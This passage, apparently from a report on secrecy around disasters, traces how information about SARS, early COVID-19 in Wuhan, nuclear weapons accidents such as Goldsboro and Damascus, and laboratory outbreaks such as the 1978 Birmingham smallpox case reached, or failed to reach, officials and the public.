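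Most outbreaks begin naturally rather than by accident, but news of them has to pass up through the same kind of hierarchy. Unlike the Soviet cases, the two epidemics also let us see whether a government can repair its upward reporting after a scandal.

### SARS and the secrecy rules

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease that attacks the lungs, infected more than 5,300 people in mainland China and killed 349. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, in mid-November 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), health workers had noticed the strange disease by mid-December. Investigators from the province and the health ministry finished a report on 27 January 2003 and marked it "top secret", so only the province's top health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days.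 The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most of the staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

The law required this secrecy. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* describes a January 1996 rule that made the most serious infectious diseases "highly secret" from the first case until the official announcement. A doctor or journalist who spoke publicly before then risked punishment for leaking state secrets. Local officials also had no legal duty to report SARS, because the infectious disease law did not list the new disease.

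Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the secret report with other provinces or with Hong Kong, where SARS soon became an epidemic. Doctors in Beijing knew little about the disease when they admitted northern China's first patient on 2 March. But the report would have been of limited help to them, because it did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious.

Text messages about a "deadly flu" spread through Guangzhou, the provincial capital, on 8 February. Three days later the province announced 305 cases, almost three months after the first. The city government declared the disease under control, and on 23 February provincial propaganda officials stopped the press from reporting on it. China's legislature was about to meet to complete a change of national leaders. The Hoover Institution attributes the silence to a desire for stability during the transition and to a habit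 of secrecy, even within the political system.

Beijing's city authorities hid the scale of the epidemic from the party leadership as well as the public. The army ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals and withheld its figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a cabinet meeting that relied on the ministry's briefing and declared SARS under effective control.

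The next evening the health minister said on television that Beijing had just 12 cases. The Japan Times' *The man who tore down the cloak of silence* (2003) describes one viewer who did not believe him, Jiang Yanyong, a 72-year-old semi-retired surgeon at a large military hospital in the city. Jiang emailed two television stations and accused the minister of lying. Neither ran the story, but Time magazine published it online on 9 April. On 17 April the party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases, and on 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. By the end of May it had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials.

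Jiang had worked among the people who knew the real numbers, and he found a publisher outside the censors' reach. His timing was also lucky. The World Health Organization (WHO) had issued a global warning about SARS in March and had just advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, so outsiders already had reason to believe a message they might have ignored in January.

The government was more open for a while afterwards, even about the armed forces. On 2 May the state news agency reported that a submarine accident had killed 70 people the month before. The government also set up an online system that let hospitals report suspected SARS cases to the health ministry and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) without going through city and provincial officials.

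Under the system, those officials still had a reason to hide cases. The Institute of Medicine volume pointed out that Beijing now held them personally responsible for cases in their areas, and that an official who feared for his post might well lie. When leaders demanded fewer SARS cases, the reported number fell. The police also investigated 107 cases of people spreading "rumours" about SARS by phone or online.

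### The first weeks in Wuhan

The most careful chronology of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic is in *COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Two former heads of government, Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, led the review for WHO's member states. On 24 December 2019, doctors in Wuhan sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatment. Genetic sequencing soon pointed to a new coronavirus resembling the one that causes SARS. On 26 December, doctors treated a woman who had been to the city's Huanan seafood market. Her husband and son had not been there, but their chest scans looked like hers, which suggested the disease was passing between people.

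The doctors told the local health authorities. The online system should have alerted Beijing directly, but The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's hospitals had deferred to local officials, who kept cases out of the system. According to the newspaper, the national health authorities first learned of the outbreak from documents leaked online. A channel that bypasses local officials is of little use if the people who should report through it still ask those officials for permission, and a scheme for reporting AI incidents could fail in the same way.

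On 30 December 2019, Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the pneumonia. A Chinese business website reported on one of them the next morning. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the report and emailed WHO, and a disease-tracking website posted a machine translation that also reached WHO's headquarters. WHO's China office noticed a bulletin on 27 cases that the commission published that afternoon. WHO learned of the outbreak in all three ways that day, and none was a formal notification from the Chinese government.

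Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, had warned former classmates in a private chat on 30 December that patients from the market had SARS. On 1 January the Wuhan police announced they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and on 3 January they made Li sign a reprimand. He later caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February. His hospital also reprimanded Ai Fen, the head of its emergency department, who had passed a laboratory report to a colleague. Li had the name of the virus slightly wrong, but his warning was more useful than anything the city had told the public.

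The Chinese magazine Caixin reported that on 1 January 2020 a provincial health official told a genetics company to stop testing samples from Wuhan and destroy those it had. On 3 January the National Health Commission, as the health ministry was now called, ordered laboratories to hand their samples to approved institutions or destroy them, and not to publish anything about the virus without permission.

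Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays* reports that three government laboratories had sequenced the virus but did not release the genome until 11 January 2020, after another Chinese laboratory had published it. An Associated Press investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) found that on 6 January health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus and had barred other researchers from working with him.

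Laboratories abroad needed the genome to design a test. WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the release, so other countries probably lost about a week to the delay. WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately", but the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reported that WHO officials were privately frustrated.

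Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. Another Associated Press investigation, included in its *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021), found that in mid-January Chinese officials ordered preparations for an epidemic while playing down the danger in public. On 20 January, Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. The government locked down Wuhan on 23 January. The Independent Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), gives the official count at that time as 581 cases and 17 deaths, but the Panel's main report gives 830 and 25.

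The public learned of the Wuhan outbreak within about a week of the first worrying laboratory result, and learned that the disease was spreading between people about three weeks after that. In the SARS epidemic, the first announcement came around two months after health workers noticed the disease. Faster sequencing and the leak on 31 December each explain some of the improvement.

### Counting Wuhan's patients from London

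Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases when a team at Imperial College London estimated how many people in the city were actually ill. *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (Imai, Dorigatti et al., 2020), published on 17 January, based the estimate on three infected travellers, two in Thailand and one in Japan.

The method treats air passengers as a random sample of the local population. Wuhan's airport served about 19 million people, and 3,301 passengers a day flew abroad from it, so a person had about a 1 in 5,756 chance of taking an international flight on any given day. Imai and colleagues assumed that ten days passed between infection and detection, with five or six days before symptoms began and four or five more before a hospital identified the case. An infected person who flew abroad in those ten days would be counted as a case in another country.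 The chance of flying abroad over ten days was about 1 in 576, so three cases abroad implied about 1,727 cases in all. The team's statistical method gave almost the same number, 1,723, for people whose symptoms had begun by 12 January.

The estimate was based on only three travellers, so its 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 427 to 4,471. The estimate fell to 996 if the airport served only the 11 million people of the city itself. It fell to 1,149 if there were two exported cases instead of three, with a lower bound of 190, still more than four times the official count.

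The calculation also assumed that infected people were as likely to fly as anyone else. The estimate was too high if the virus had mainly infected wealthier people or if patients were going abroad for treatment. It was too low if some infected travellers came home before they fell ill. The estimate covered only people sick enough to need a hospital, so total infections were certainly higher. Five days later, a second report with the same title used seven exported cases and raised the estimate to 4,000, with a range of 1,000 to 9,700. China's confirmed total had by then risen to 440.

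The estimate could not show whether officials were hiding cases or failing to find them. The count could have been low for innocent reasons. Wuhan's hospitals received a test for the virus only around 11 January, and the early case definition excluded people with mild symptoms. A year later, Wuhan's disease control centre searched the national reporting system and identified 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019.

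The official case counts look more suspicious. Chinese officials told WHO about 44 cases on 3 January, and the confirmed total on 16 January was 41. In a fast-spreading epidemic, the count would normally rise over two weeks. For most of that time the city and then the province were holding their annual political congresses, and the national legislature had also met during SARS. Local leaders had a motive to keep the count down, but the timing does not prove that they did.

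### Who was responsible?

In December 2019, most of the information about the outbreak was in Wuhan, as was most of the responsibility for handling it. In *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak*, the political scientist Yanzhong Huang argues that China's disease surveillance had improved since SARS but that the pattern of cover-up and inaction was similar. He thinks local leaders and health authorities played a larger part in that pattern than they had during SARS.

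Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, defended himself on state television on 27 January 2020 by saying that a local government could release information about the outbreak only with authorisation from above. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the infectious disease law had a similar rule at the time of SARS, when provinces could announce an epidemic only after the health ministry authorised them to.

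Beijing bore much of the responsibility from 3 January at the latest. By then, national officials knew of the outbreak, had briefed WHO and had told laboratories not to publish. The government laboratories that held back the genome were also under their authority. National officials didn't necessarily have a single plan to deceive the world. The Associated Press attributed the genome delay to tight information controls and rivalry within the public health system, and the officials may not have known how many cases Wuhan had missed. But by mid-January they were worried enough to prepare for an epidemic, and they still waited several days to warn the public, as millions of people were setting off for the Lunar New Year holiday.

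The party leadership afterwards put most of the blame on local officials. In February it replaced the party chiefs of Wuhan and of Hubei, the surrounding province. In March, investigators from Beijing found that the police had wrongly reprimanded Li, and the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised. No national health official of comparable rank lost their post, whereas the health minister had lost his in 2003.

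The Chinese government gives a different account. In a June 2020 white paper, it said it had acted openly and responsibly, kept WHO and other countries informed from 3 January, and given the rest of the world more time by locking down Wuhan. Health officials said they had ordered the destruction of samples because some laboratories were not equipped to handle a dangerous virus safely.

Part of this account is true. The Independent Panel confirms the briefing of 3 January, praises the diligence of Wuhan's doctors and reports that the lockdown rapidly reduced the spread. Safety is also a reasonable ground for destroying samples held in an unsuitable laboratory, but not for forbidding scientists to publish a genome, because genetic sequence data cannot infect anyone.

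The Panel aimed to explain what had happened, not to assign blame, so its criticism of China is brief. Its *Second report on progress* (2021) found that local and national health authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January. The report also criticised WHO for continuing to say there was no definitive evidence of spread between people when WHO could have told countries to assume it was happening. WHO's rules slowed it down by requiring it to verify reports with the government concerned and to treat much of the information as confidential.

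The Panel was harsher about what other governments did next. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, when 18 countries outside China had cases, but most governments did little until March. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Governments that ignored a public emergency in February might also have ignored a warning in early January, so it is hard to say how many lives an earlier announcement would have saved. But the few that reacted quickly could have started sooner, and people in Wuhan could have protected themselves.

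### What secrecy did to the search for the origin

Scientists still do not know how the virus first infected people. It may have passed naturally from an animal, directly from a bat or through another species in the wildlife trade, or a researcher may have caught it while collecting samples or working in a laboratory. In 2021 WHO set up a group of 27 experts to weigh the evidence, and the group reported its findings in *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025).

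Much of the evidence for a natural origin of Covid-19 comes from the Huanan market. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at the market, visited it or lived near it. Swabs from some of its stalls contained both the virus and DNA from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it. The SARS virus had probably reached people through the wildlife trade. But nobody has found an infected animal from the Huanan market, and the cases may cluster there partly because doctors looked for patients with links to it. Infected people may also have brought the Covid-19 virus to the market and spread it there.

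The case for a laboratory origin starts with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses and had held a sample of one of the pandemic virus's closest known relatives since about 2013. Laboratory workers have caught viruses at work before, including SARS in Beijing in 2004. The pandemic virus also has a furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells. Its closest known relatives lack one, and scientists have inserted such sites into other coronaviruses in experiments. However, these sites also evolve naturally in more distant coronaviruses. The virus in the institute's sample was only 96.1 per cent genetically identical to the pandemic virus, too different to be its direct ancestor, and nobody has shown that any laboratory had a closer relative.

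American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus that causes Covid-19. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy favoured a laboratory accident. The CIA was undecided until January 2025, when it judged a laboratory origin more likely, with low confidence. The agencies had agreed in 2021 that Chinese officials did not know of the virus before the outbreak.

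WHO's expert group concluded that the available scientific evidence best supports a natural origin, but could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 of the original 27 members have since repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence points to an animal origin. Not all members had agreed on the group's report. Those from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth member resigned two weeks before publication. One of the authors objected to considering a laboratory accident at all.

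The Chinese government had a large say in what evidence about the pandemic's origin was available. Scientists could test the hypothesis of a natural origin with virus genomes, patients' addresses and swabs from the market. They needed staff health records, safety audits and lists of stored viruses to test the laboratory hypothesis. WHO asked for records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the city's disease control centre, and China refused. In 2021, the institute's staff assured a visiting international team that they had followed proper procedures, but the team did not inspect the laboratories. The shortage of evidence for a laboratory accident is therefore weaker evidence against one than it would be if outsiders had been able to investigate.

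China also withheld data that might have strengthened the case for a natural origin. The expert group never received precise information on which animals the market sold, how many, or which farms supplied them. Chinese scientists swabbed the market in early 2020 but released the genetic data only in 2023. The experts learned of these data from foreign researchers who had come across and analysed them.

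China investigated the animals much more openly after SARS than after the Wuhan outbreak. When SARS reappeared at the end of 2003, officials found the virus in 14 of 18 animals tested from a market in Guangdong. They then visited farms in 12 provinces that had supplied the market with civets, and published the results, which were negative. The expert group has seen no comparable study of the farms that supplied Wuhan.

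Some of the evidence is missing for reasons other than secrecy. Officials closed and disinfected the Huanan market within two days of the first urgent notice, which was sensible if they thought the market was spreading a deadly disease. But doing so probably removed many of the live animals before anyone could test them. Investigators later sampled 457 animals in and around the market, few of them from the species most likely to carry the virus, and all tested negative.

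China's refusal, like Moscow's refusal to open Sverdlovsk, is weak evidence of guilt. China would have an obvious reason for secrecy if a laboratory had leaked the virus, but it would also have one if the virus came from the market, because the records could expose an illegal wildlife trade that officials had tolerated. The American agencies suggested in 2021 that China's leaders were obstructive partly because they did not know where an investigation would lead.

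The Chinese government considers its part of the investigation finished. In its white paper of April 2025, it suggests that the virus arrived on imported frozen food and calls for investigators to look at laboratories in other countries. The expert group found no evidence for the frozen food explanation. Other countries have withheld information too. The United States has not given WHO the data behind its intelligence assessments, and Germany said that it was still preparing its own report. When it published the experts' findings, WHO (2025) appealed to China and any other country with information about the virus's origin to share it.

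Some of the evidence may now be impossible to recover, such as the virus in animals that left the market in January 2020. Other evidence may need only permission to be released. Chinese researchers uploaded 508 virus sequences to a national database, all from patients who fell ill in the first two months of 2020. WHO has asked for them, but China had still not released them when the experts reported in June 2025.

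## Goldsboro, Damascus and Windscale: nuclear accidents in the United States and Britain

Eleven days after the waste tank exploded near Kyshtym, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a plutonium plant in north-west England. The Soviet public waited nearly 32 years for an official account of Kyshtym, but the British public knew about Windscale within days. In Britain and the United States, people who saw an accident could tell a newspaper, so the government could seldom hide that one had happened, though it could still hide the cause or how close the accident had come to being much worse.

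### Windscale, 1957

After the Windscale fire of 10 October 1957, the authorities destroyed milk from the area for about a month over radiation fears, according to Wikipedia's *Windscale fire*, which they could hardly have done in secret. On 15 October the chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant, announced an inquiry under Sir William Penney. Penney's committee interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, and on 8 November the government published a white paper based on its findings. But the public could not read the committee's own report, since reprinted as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, until January 1988.

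The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was negotiating to restore nuclear co-operation with the United States. Richard Wakeford, who edits the journal that reprinted the report, says in IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* that Macmillan feared the failings it identified would jeopardise the talks. Co-operation resumed the following year. Taylor (1988), in *Windscale accident papers released*, reported a second reason, also unrelated to keeping information from an enemy. Government files showed that Macmillan had ordered a rewrite after warnings that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry.

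It is harder to say how much the public missed. According to Hansard (1988), the record of parliamentary debates, the energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament in January 1988 that the newly released papers contained nothing about the fire's causes or effects that was not already public. But that information could have come out by other routes over the previous 30 years, so his answer does not show that the white paper had been complete. The government was still withholding some of the Windscale papers, and Hansard records that the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, declined to list them.

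Officials hid an earlier accident at Windscale more successfully. Wikipedia's article says that the plant leaked radioactive strontium in early 1957 and that the government covered it up.

### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber carrying two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs sprang a fuel leak and broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew died. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons. The crash made the front pages, and *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina* quotes a banner headline about a jet carrying "A-Weapons". The Air Force said there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

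A Mark 39 bomb was supposed to explode only after a series of events. *The final switch*, by the historian Wellerstein (2013), quotes a description of them from a 1987 review by Sandia, the American laboratory that engineers the arming and safety systems of nuclear weapons. A crew member first had to arm a generator by pulling a pin out of the bomb with a cord that ran to the cockpit. As the bomb fell from the aircraft, a cable would come loose and the generator would begin to supply power. Pressure switches would respond to the fall, a parachute would open, a timer would run, and batteries would come on. When the bomb hit the ground, another switch would send the signal to fire.

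When the aircraft broke up at Goldsboro, the bomb bay twisted and pulled the pin out of one bomb. The rest of the sequence followed, including the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because one more safeguard, a ready-safe switch, was still set to "safe". The crew could move it to "armed" only by sending a 28-volt signal from the cockpit.

The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery. The bomb plunged deep into mud. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that the impact turned its switch to "armed" but broke the contacts the bomb needed to fire. The recovery team never found one part, which contained enriched uranium, and the government obtained a legal right to stop anyone from digging there.

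Accounts differ on how close the first bomb came to exploding. In 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told a meeting of officials that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted a nuclear explosion. Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes that, by Jones's count, three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed. The fourth, however, worked as its designers intended. A film that Sandia made for its own staff presents both interpretations, then adds that ready-safe switches had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents.

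Those incidents show that the switch was unreliable, but not how unreliable, because the film does not report how often it had worked. None of these accounts gives a figure for the risk that mattered at Goldsboro, which was that a disintegrating aircraft would send a stray signal down the right wire. But the break-up had already pulled the pin, which was one of the crew's jobs, so it would be rash to call the risk "negligible", the word the Joint Chiefs of Staff had used in 1958 about accidental detonations of such weapons.

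Some readers objected in 2013 that this kind of bomb can't go off by accident, because its explosives all have to detonate at the same instant. Wellerstein answers that the danger was that the bomb's own firing system would detonate them together, as it was designed to do.

Jones wrote his memo about a popular account of the accident. He found errors in the account, including an exaggerated yield, but agreed that the bomb had come close to exploding. So the public had a version of the story in the 1960s but could not check it against the opinion of someone with access to the evidence. The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo under the Freedom of Information Act while researching his book *Command and Control*. KVPR (2013) reported that he gave it to The Guardian on 20 September 2013, more than 52 years after the crash.

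Sandia's technical report from February 1961 first came out heavily redacted, and the government released a much fuller version only in 2021. Even specialists found the redacted version hard to follow. The National Security Archive published that version in June 2014 and said that the second bomb had come closer to exploding, but corrected this two days later after hearing from Schlosser.

### Damascus, 1980

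On the evening of 18 September 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket. It fell about 80 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank. At about three the next morning the missile exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 other people and blowing a 740-ton door off the silo. According to the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)*, the nuclear warhead landed about 100 feet from the entry gate and leaked no radioactive material.

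Wire services had reported the fuel leak the evening before, and reporters were already outside the site. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Explosive era* (2015) describes at least a dozen press vehicles there. Two men from a local radio station took cover behind the sheriff's car as debris fell, then drove back to the studio and were on the air within about 20 minutes.

The Air Force would not say whether the missile had carried a warhead. Its policy was neither to confirm nor to deny the presence of nuclear weapons anywhere. But staff at the radio station told 501 Life's *Titan II anniversary* that they had heard officials on the police scanner discussing the search for the warhead. A sheriff from a neighbouring county had learned of the warhead from military radio. Three days after the explosion, the New Zealand newspaper The Press carried his account on its front page in *N-warhead blown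 clear* (1980).

The secret therefore got out, but the policy still kept information from people who needed it. The radio station asked whether there was radioactive material at the site, and the Air Force would not answer. The local sheriff, who was evacuating residents, recalled that a soldier in a mask told him he didn't need one but refused to hand over his own. According to Salon (2016), the military at first would not tell even Vice President Walter Mondale whether the missile was armed.

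A congressional inquiry recommended changing the policy for accident sites. The Pentagon's later summary of the explosion, which *The Broken Arrow Project* reproduces, acknowledges the warhead.

The policy also had to suit the host government when an accident happened abroad. In 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, scattering plutonium and dropping a hydrogen bomb into the Mediterranean. The Spanish government wanted the nuclear aspect kept quiet, and American press officers told journalists that they had still not found "the thing that is not a bomb".

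### How many accidents?

The Pentagon published its first list of nuclear weapons accidents in 1968 and later extended it (Maggelet and Oskins, *How Many Broken Arrows?*, 2014). The best-known version is the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*. The Damascus explosion prompted it, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2013).

Schlosser obtained a much longer record, the Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967). The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites another high count, from a 1970s study.

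| Count | Period | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | To 1968 | Accidents on the Pentagon's first list | Maggelet and Oskins |
| 32 | 1950–1980 | Accidents on the later list | Department of Defense |
| About 1,000 | July 1957 to March 1967 | Accidents and lesser incidents, some with training weapons | Defense Atomic Support Agency |
| At least 1,200 | 1950–1968 | Individual weapons involved in incidents | William J. Perry Project |

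These totals count different things, so they do not show that the Pentagon hid a thousand near-disasters. Some entries in the 1967 record are trivial, such as a damaged case of detonators. In one of the more alarming entries, a crew unloaded a training bomb without disconnecting its arming wires from the aircraft. The wires came out as the crew lowered the bomb, and the bomb ran through its full normal firing sequence. It was inert, but three other reports described almost the same mistake. In another case, a crew member who had been on a 22-hour mission meant to operate the bomb-bay doors and released a hydrogen bomb instead.

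The official list is a poor guide to danger for another reason. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser says that half of the 32 accidents on the list could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core. Yet the list omits a fire at the Lakenheath air base in England in January 1961. A fighter's fuel tanks fell onto the runway and ignited, and flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb mounted under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's conventional explosives could detonate. The American and British governments denied that the accident had happened. Schlosser thinks accidents at overseas bases were easier to hide, which fits the contrast with Damascus, where the witnesses included local reporters.

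### What classification did inside the system

Secrecy kept accident reports from some of the engineers responsible for preventing accidents. Robert Peurifoy and William Stevens were Sandia's leading safety engineers during the Cold War, but neither had seen the 1967 record until Schlosser showed it to them. They had never heard of many of the accidents in it and were greatly upset. The record was meant for "commanders and personnel who have nuclear weapons responsibilities", which should have included both men.

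The man who wrote a 1959 safety study at Sandia struggled to get accident data from the armed services. He recommended that the Defense Department report every accident and incident to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of weapons design. The National Security Archive has not been able to establish whether the department ever set up such an arrangement.

Some reports did reach the laboratories in time to help. In December 1964 a small rocket went off by accident in a missile silo in South Dakota and knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor. The Air Force requested help but was ready to move the warhead without it. A laboratory official told it to wait for people who knew the design, who worried, among other things, that static electricity could trigger a detonation. The National Security Archive has published Sandia's report on the accident, which recommended that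 the laboratories send staff to future accidents "whether requested or not". Sandia's secret investigation of Goldsboro also led to advice to hurry the removal of the cords that had pulled out the pins.

Classification later also limited who could read the lessons. After retiring, Stevens wrote a history of Sandia's safety work and tried to keep its classification low so that government specialists could read it, but Sandia restricted it more tightly than he wanted. He wrote a shorter version, and the Department of Energy raised its classification too. The National Security Archive requested the history in 2014 and published a censored copy in 2022.

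### Sixteen years of warnings

Stevens's history also describes how long officials resisted the engineers' warnings. In the late 1960s, after the accident at Palomares and another in Greenland, a government review set a stricter safety standard, which limited the annual risk of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million for the whole stockpile. Sandia's engineers burned and crushed weapon parts and concluded that they could not predict how older weapons would behave in a fire or crash.

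In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, signed a letter saying that the government should retire or modify seven weapons carried by aircraft. Stevens called the official response "mostly delaying actions". When engineers showed defence officials a board of burnt components, the officials angrily took it as an attack on their management of the stockpile. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had ever exploded by accident, they could do more studies and wait for better weapons. The Defense Department accepted the engineers' recommendations in principle in 1979, but a Sandia review in 1987 still raised concerns about four weapons that the laboratory had marked as urgent in the 1970s.

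The SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile whose warhead was on Fowler's list, stayed on bombers that were fuelled and ready to take off. On 23 May 1990 the directors of the three weapons laboratories publicly told a Senate subcommittee that the Air Force should remove it. They feared that a fire on board could make the missiles explode and scatter radioactive material. The Air Force replied that the missile was safe, according to a Washington Post story in the Roanoke Times (1990). On 8 June the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, ordered the missiles off the bombers, as the Roanoke Times' *Cheney Grounds Missiles* (1990) reported. He made the ban permanent by the end of the year.

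Cheney acted 16 years after Fowler's letter and 16 days after the public hearing. The hearing was one of several reasons. President Bush had heard about the missile's problems in January, another safety study was due in June, and the Cold War was ending, which made it easier to do without missiles on alert.

That December, a panel of physicists told Congress in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990) that serious problems had gone unattended for at least a decade. It found that the programme for improving existing weapons had a limited budget and had put new weapons first. Designers had given priority to range and explosive power, partly because officials believed the weapons were already safe enough. The government began modifying one of the most worrying bombs in 1984, then stopped a year later because the money ran out.

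Cost and military priorities explain the delay better than secrecy does, because the officials who resisted the changes had security clearances, and some had seen the burnt components themselves. But secrecy helped them keep resisting. Voters and most members of Congress could not ask whether safer bombs were worth the money, because they did not know that the bombs' engineers were worried. Peurifoy and his colleagues kept their clearances and argued their case in classified briefings, and officials could respond by ordering another study.

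## Laboratory accidents that governments disclosed: Birmingham 1978, Beijing 2004 and Lanzhou 2019

Some governments have admitted a laboratory accident while the people it infected were still in hospital. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a survey of 309 reported incidents between 2000 and 2021 in which laboratory staff caught a pathogen or a pathogen escaped. Because the survey covers only reported incidents, it can't show how many stayed hidden. Three well-documented cases, one British and two Chinese, give a better idea of what makes a government disclose an accident and what it may still leave out.

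### Smallpox in Birmingham

Janet Parker, a 40-year-old photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978. One of her doctors thought her rash was a reaction to medicine. On 24 August a hospital suspected smallpox, although the last known natural case had been in Somalia in October 1977. That evening the hospital sent fluid from her blisters to the regional smallpox laboratory, on the floor below Parker's studio. Its head, Henry Bedson, examined the fluid under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles of a pox virus.

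The authorities ordered the laboratory to close the next day. They traced and vaccinated Parker's contacts, and on 30 August the government asked the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to lead an inquiry, because the public was already worried about the laboratory. People therefore knew of the accident and its probable source within six days of the diagnosis. Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Bedson killed himself soon after the inquiry began. In November, a minister told Parliament that Parker had worked in the same building as a laboratory doing smallpox research (Hansard, 1978).

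Shooter (1980), in *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox*, had "no doubt" that the virus came from that laboratory. Tests could not distinguish Parker's virus from a strain called Abid, which staff had handled on 24 and 25 July, about the time she was infected. The laboratory was due to give up smallpox work at the end of the year, and staff were hurrying to finish. The pace of work may have risen tenfold since May. Staff sucked infected fluid out of as many as 90 dishes in a session on an open bench, because the safety cabinet was too small. They also walked into the outer laboratory in the gowns and gloves they had worn to handle the virus.

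Shooter's team was less sure how the virus had reached Parker, who had apparently never entered the laboratory. It thought the most probable route was a service duct from the outer laboratory to a small room above, where Parker telephoned suppliers several times a day. On 25 July she had placed an unusually large number of orders. When investigators released a tracer in the laboratory, some of it came up the duct. The main argument for this route was that hardly anyone else used that telephone, which could explain why only Parker fell ill. But a colleague who often visited the outer laboratory had also consulted Parker in late July, and might have carried the virus to her on hands or clothes.

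In October 1979 the Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, took the university to court. Experts on smallpox testified that the duct was a very unlikely route. They calculated that for one particle to reach the telephone room, staff would have had to suck up 53,700 litres of infected fluid, which would have taken 20,000 years at the rate they were working. The court also heard evidence that engineers had damaged the seals on the duct while fumigating the building after the outbreak. One of the smallpox experts, Keith Dumbell, had matched Parker's virus to the Abid strain for Shooter, so he was disputing only the virus's route, not its source.

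The calculation is a serious objection to the idea that routine work sent the virus up the duct. It is less convincing against an unnoticed spill, or against Shooter's suggestion that a contaminated centrifuge near the duct blew virus into the air. The magistrates dismissed the case without publishing their reasons, and nobody knows how Parker caught smallpox.

Shooter delivered his report in December 1978, but the government did not publish it until July 1980. Hansard (1979) reprints a letter explaining that, on legal advice, the minister could not publish the report while the prosecution was pending. But he had sent advance copies to Parker's trade union and other organisations, and the union's leader gave the report to the press, so the delay kept little from the public. The report was also embarrassing for the government, which had approved the laboratory in 1976 on the advice of its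 own expert group. Four of the inquiry's six members belonged to that group, yet the report named the group among the bodies that had failed to make the work safe.

The same laboratory had probably infected another photographer 12 years earlier. In February 1966 a man who worked in the studio Parker later used caught a milder form of smallpox, and the outbreak spread to 73 people, none of whom died. The laboratory had been growing the milder virus that month. Smallpox was still common in much of the world, so most people assumed a traveller had brought it. Neither the university nor the city held a formal inquiry, but the head of the department asked two outside experts to check the laboratory's safety, and they were satisfied.

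Shooter found no sign that anyone had knowingly hidden the source in 1966, so this was not strictly a concealed accident. Still, the public didn't learn the probable cause for 12 years. By 1978 officials could no longer blame a traveller, because nobody outside a laboratory was known to have smallpox.

### SARS in Beijing

In late March 2004, less than a year after the SARS epidemic, a 26-year-old woman fell ill with the disease after working for two weeks at the National Institute of Virology in Beijing. A 31-year-old man who worked in the same laboratory fell ill with SARS in mid-April. The institute, part of China CDC, had been experimenting with the live virus, but according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004), neither patient was known to have handled it.

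The infected workers may have caught the virus from samples that their colleagues thought were harmless. Staff had treated some of the virus in a high-security laboratory to inactivate it, then used it in experiments in an ordinary laboratory. Infection Control Today's *Investigation into China's Recent SARS Outbreak Yields Important Lessons* reports WHO's finding that these experiments took place when all the infected workers were there and could have caught the disease. If the treatment had failed to kill all the virus, that would explain the infections. WHO recommended checking the inactivation method and said it could not rule out other causes.

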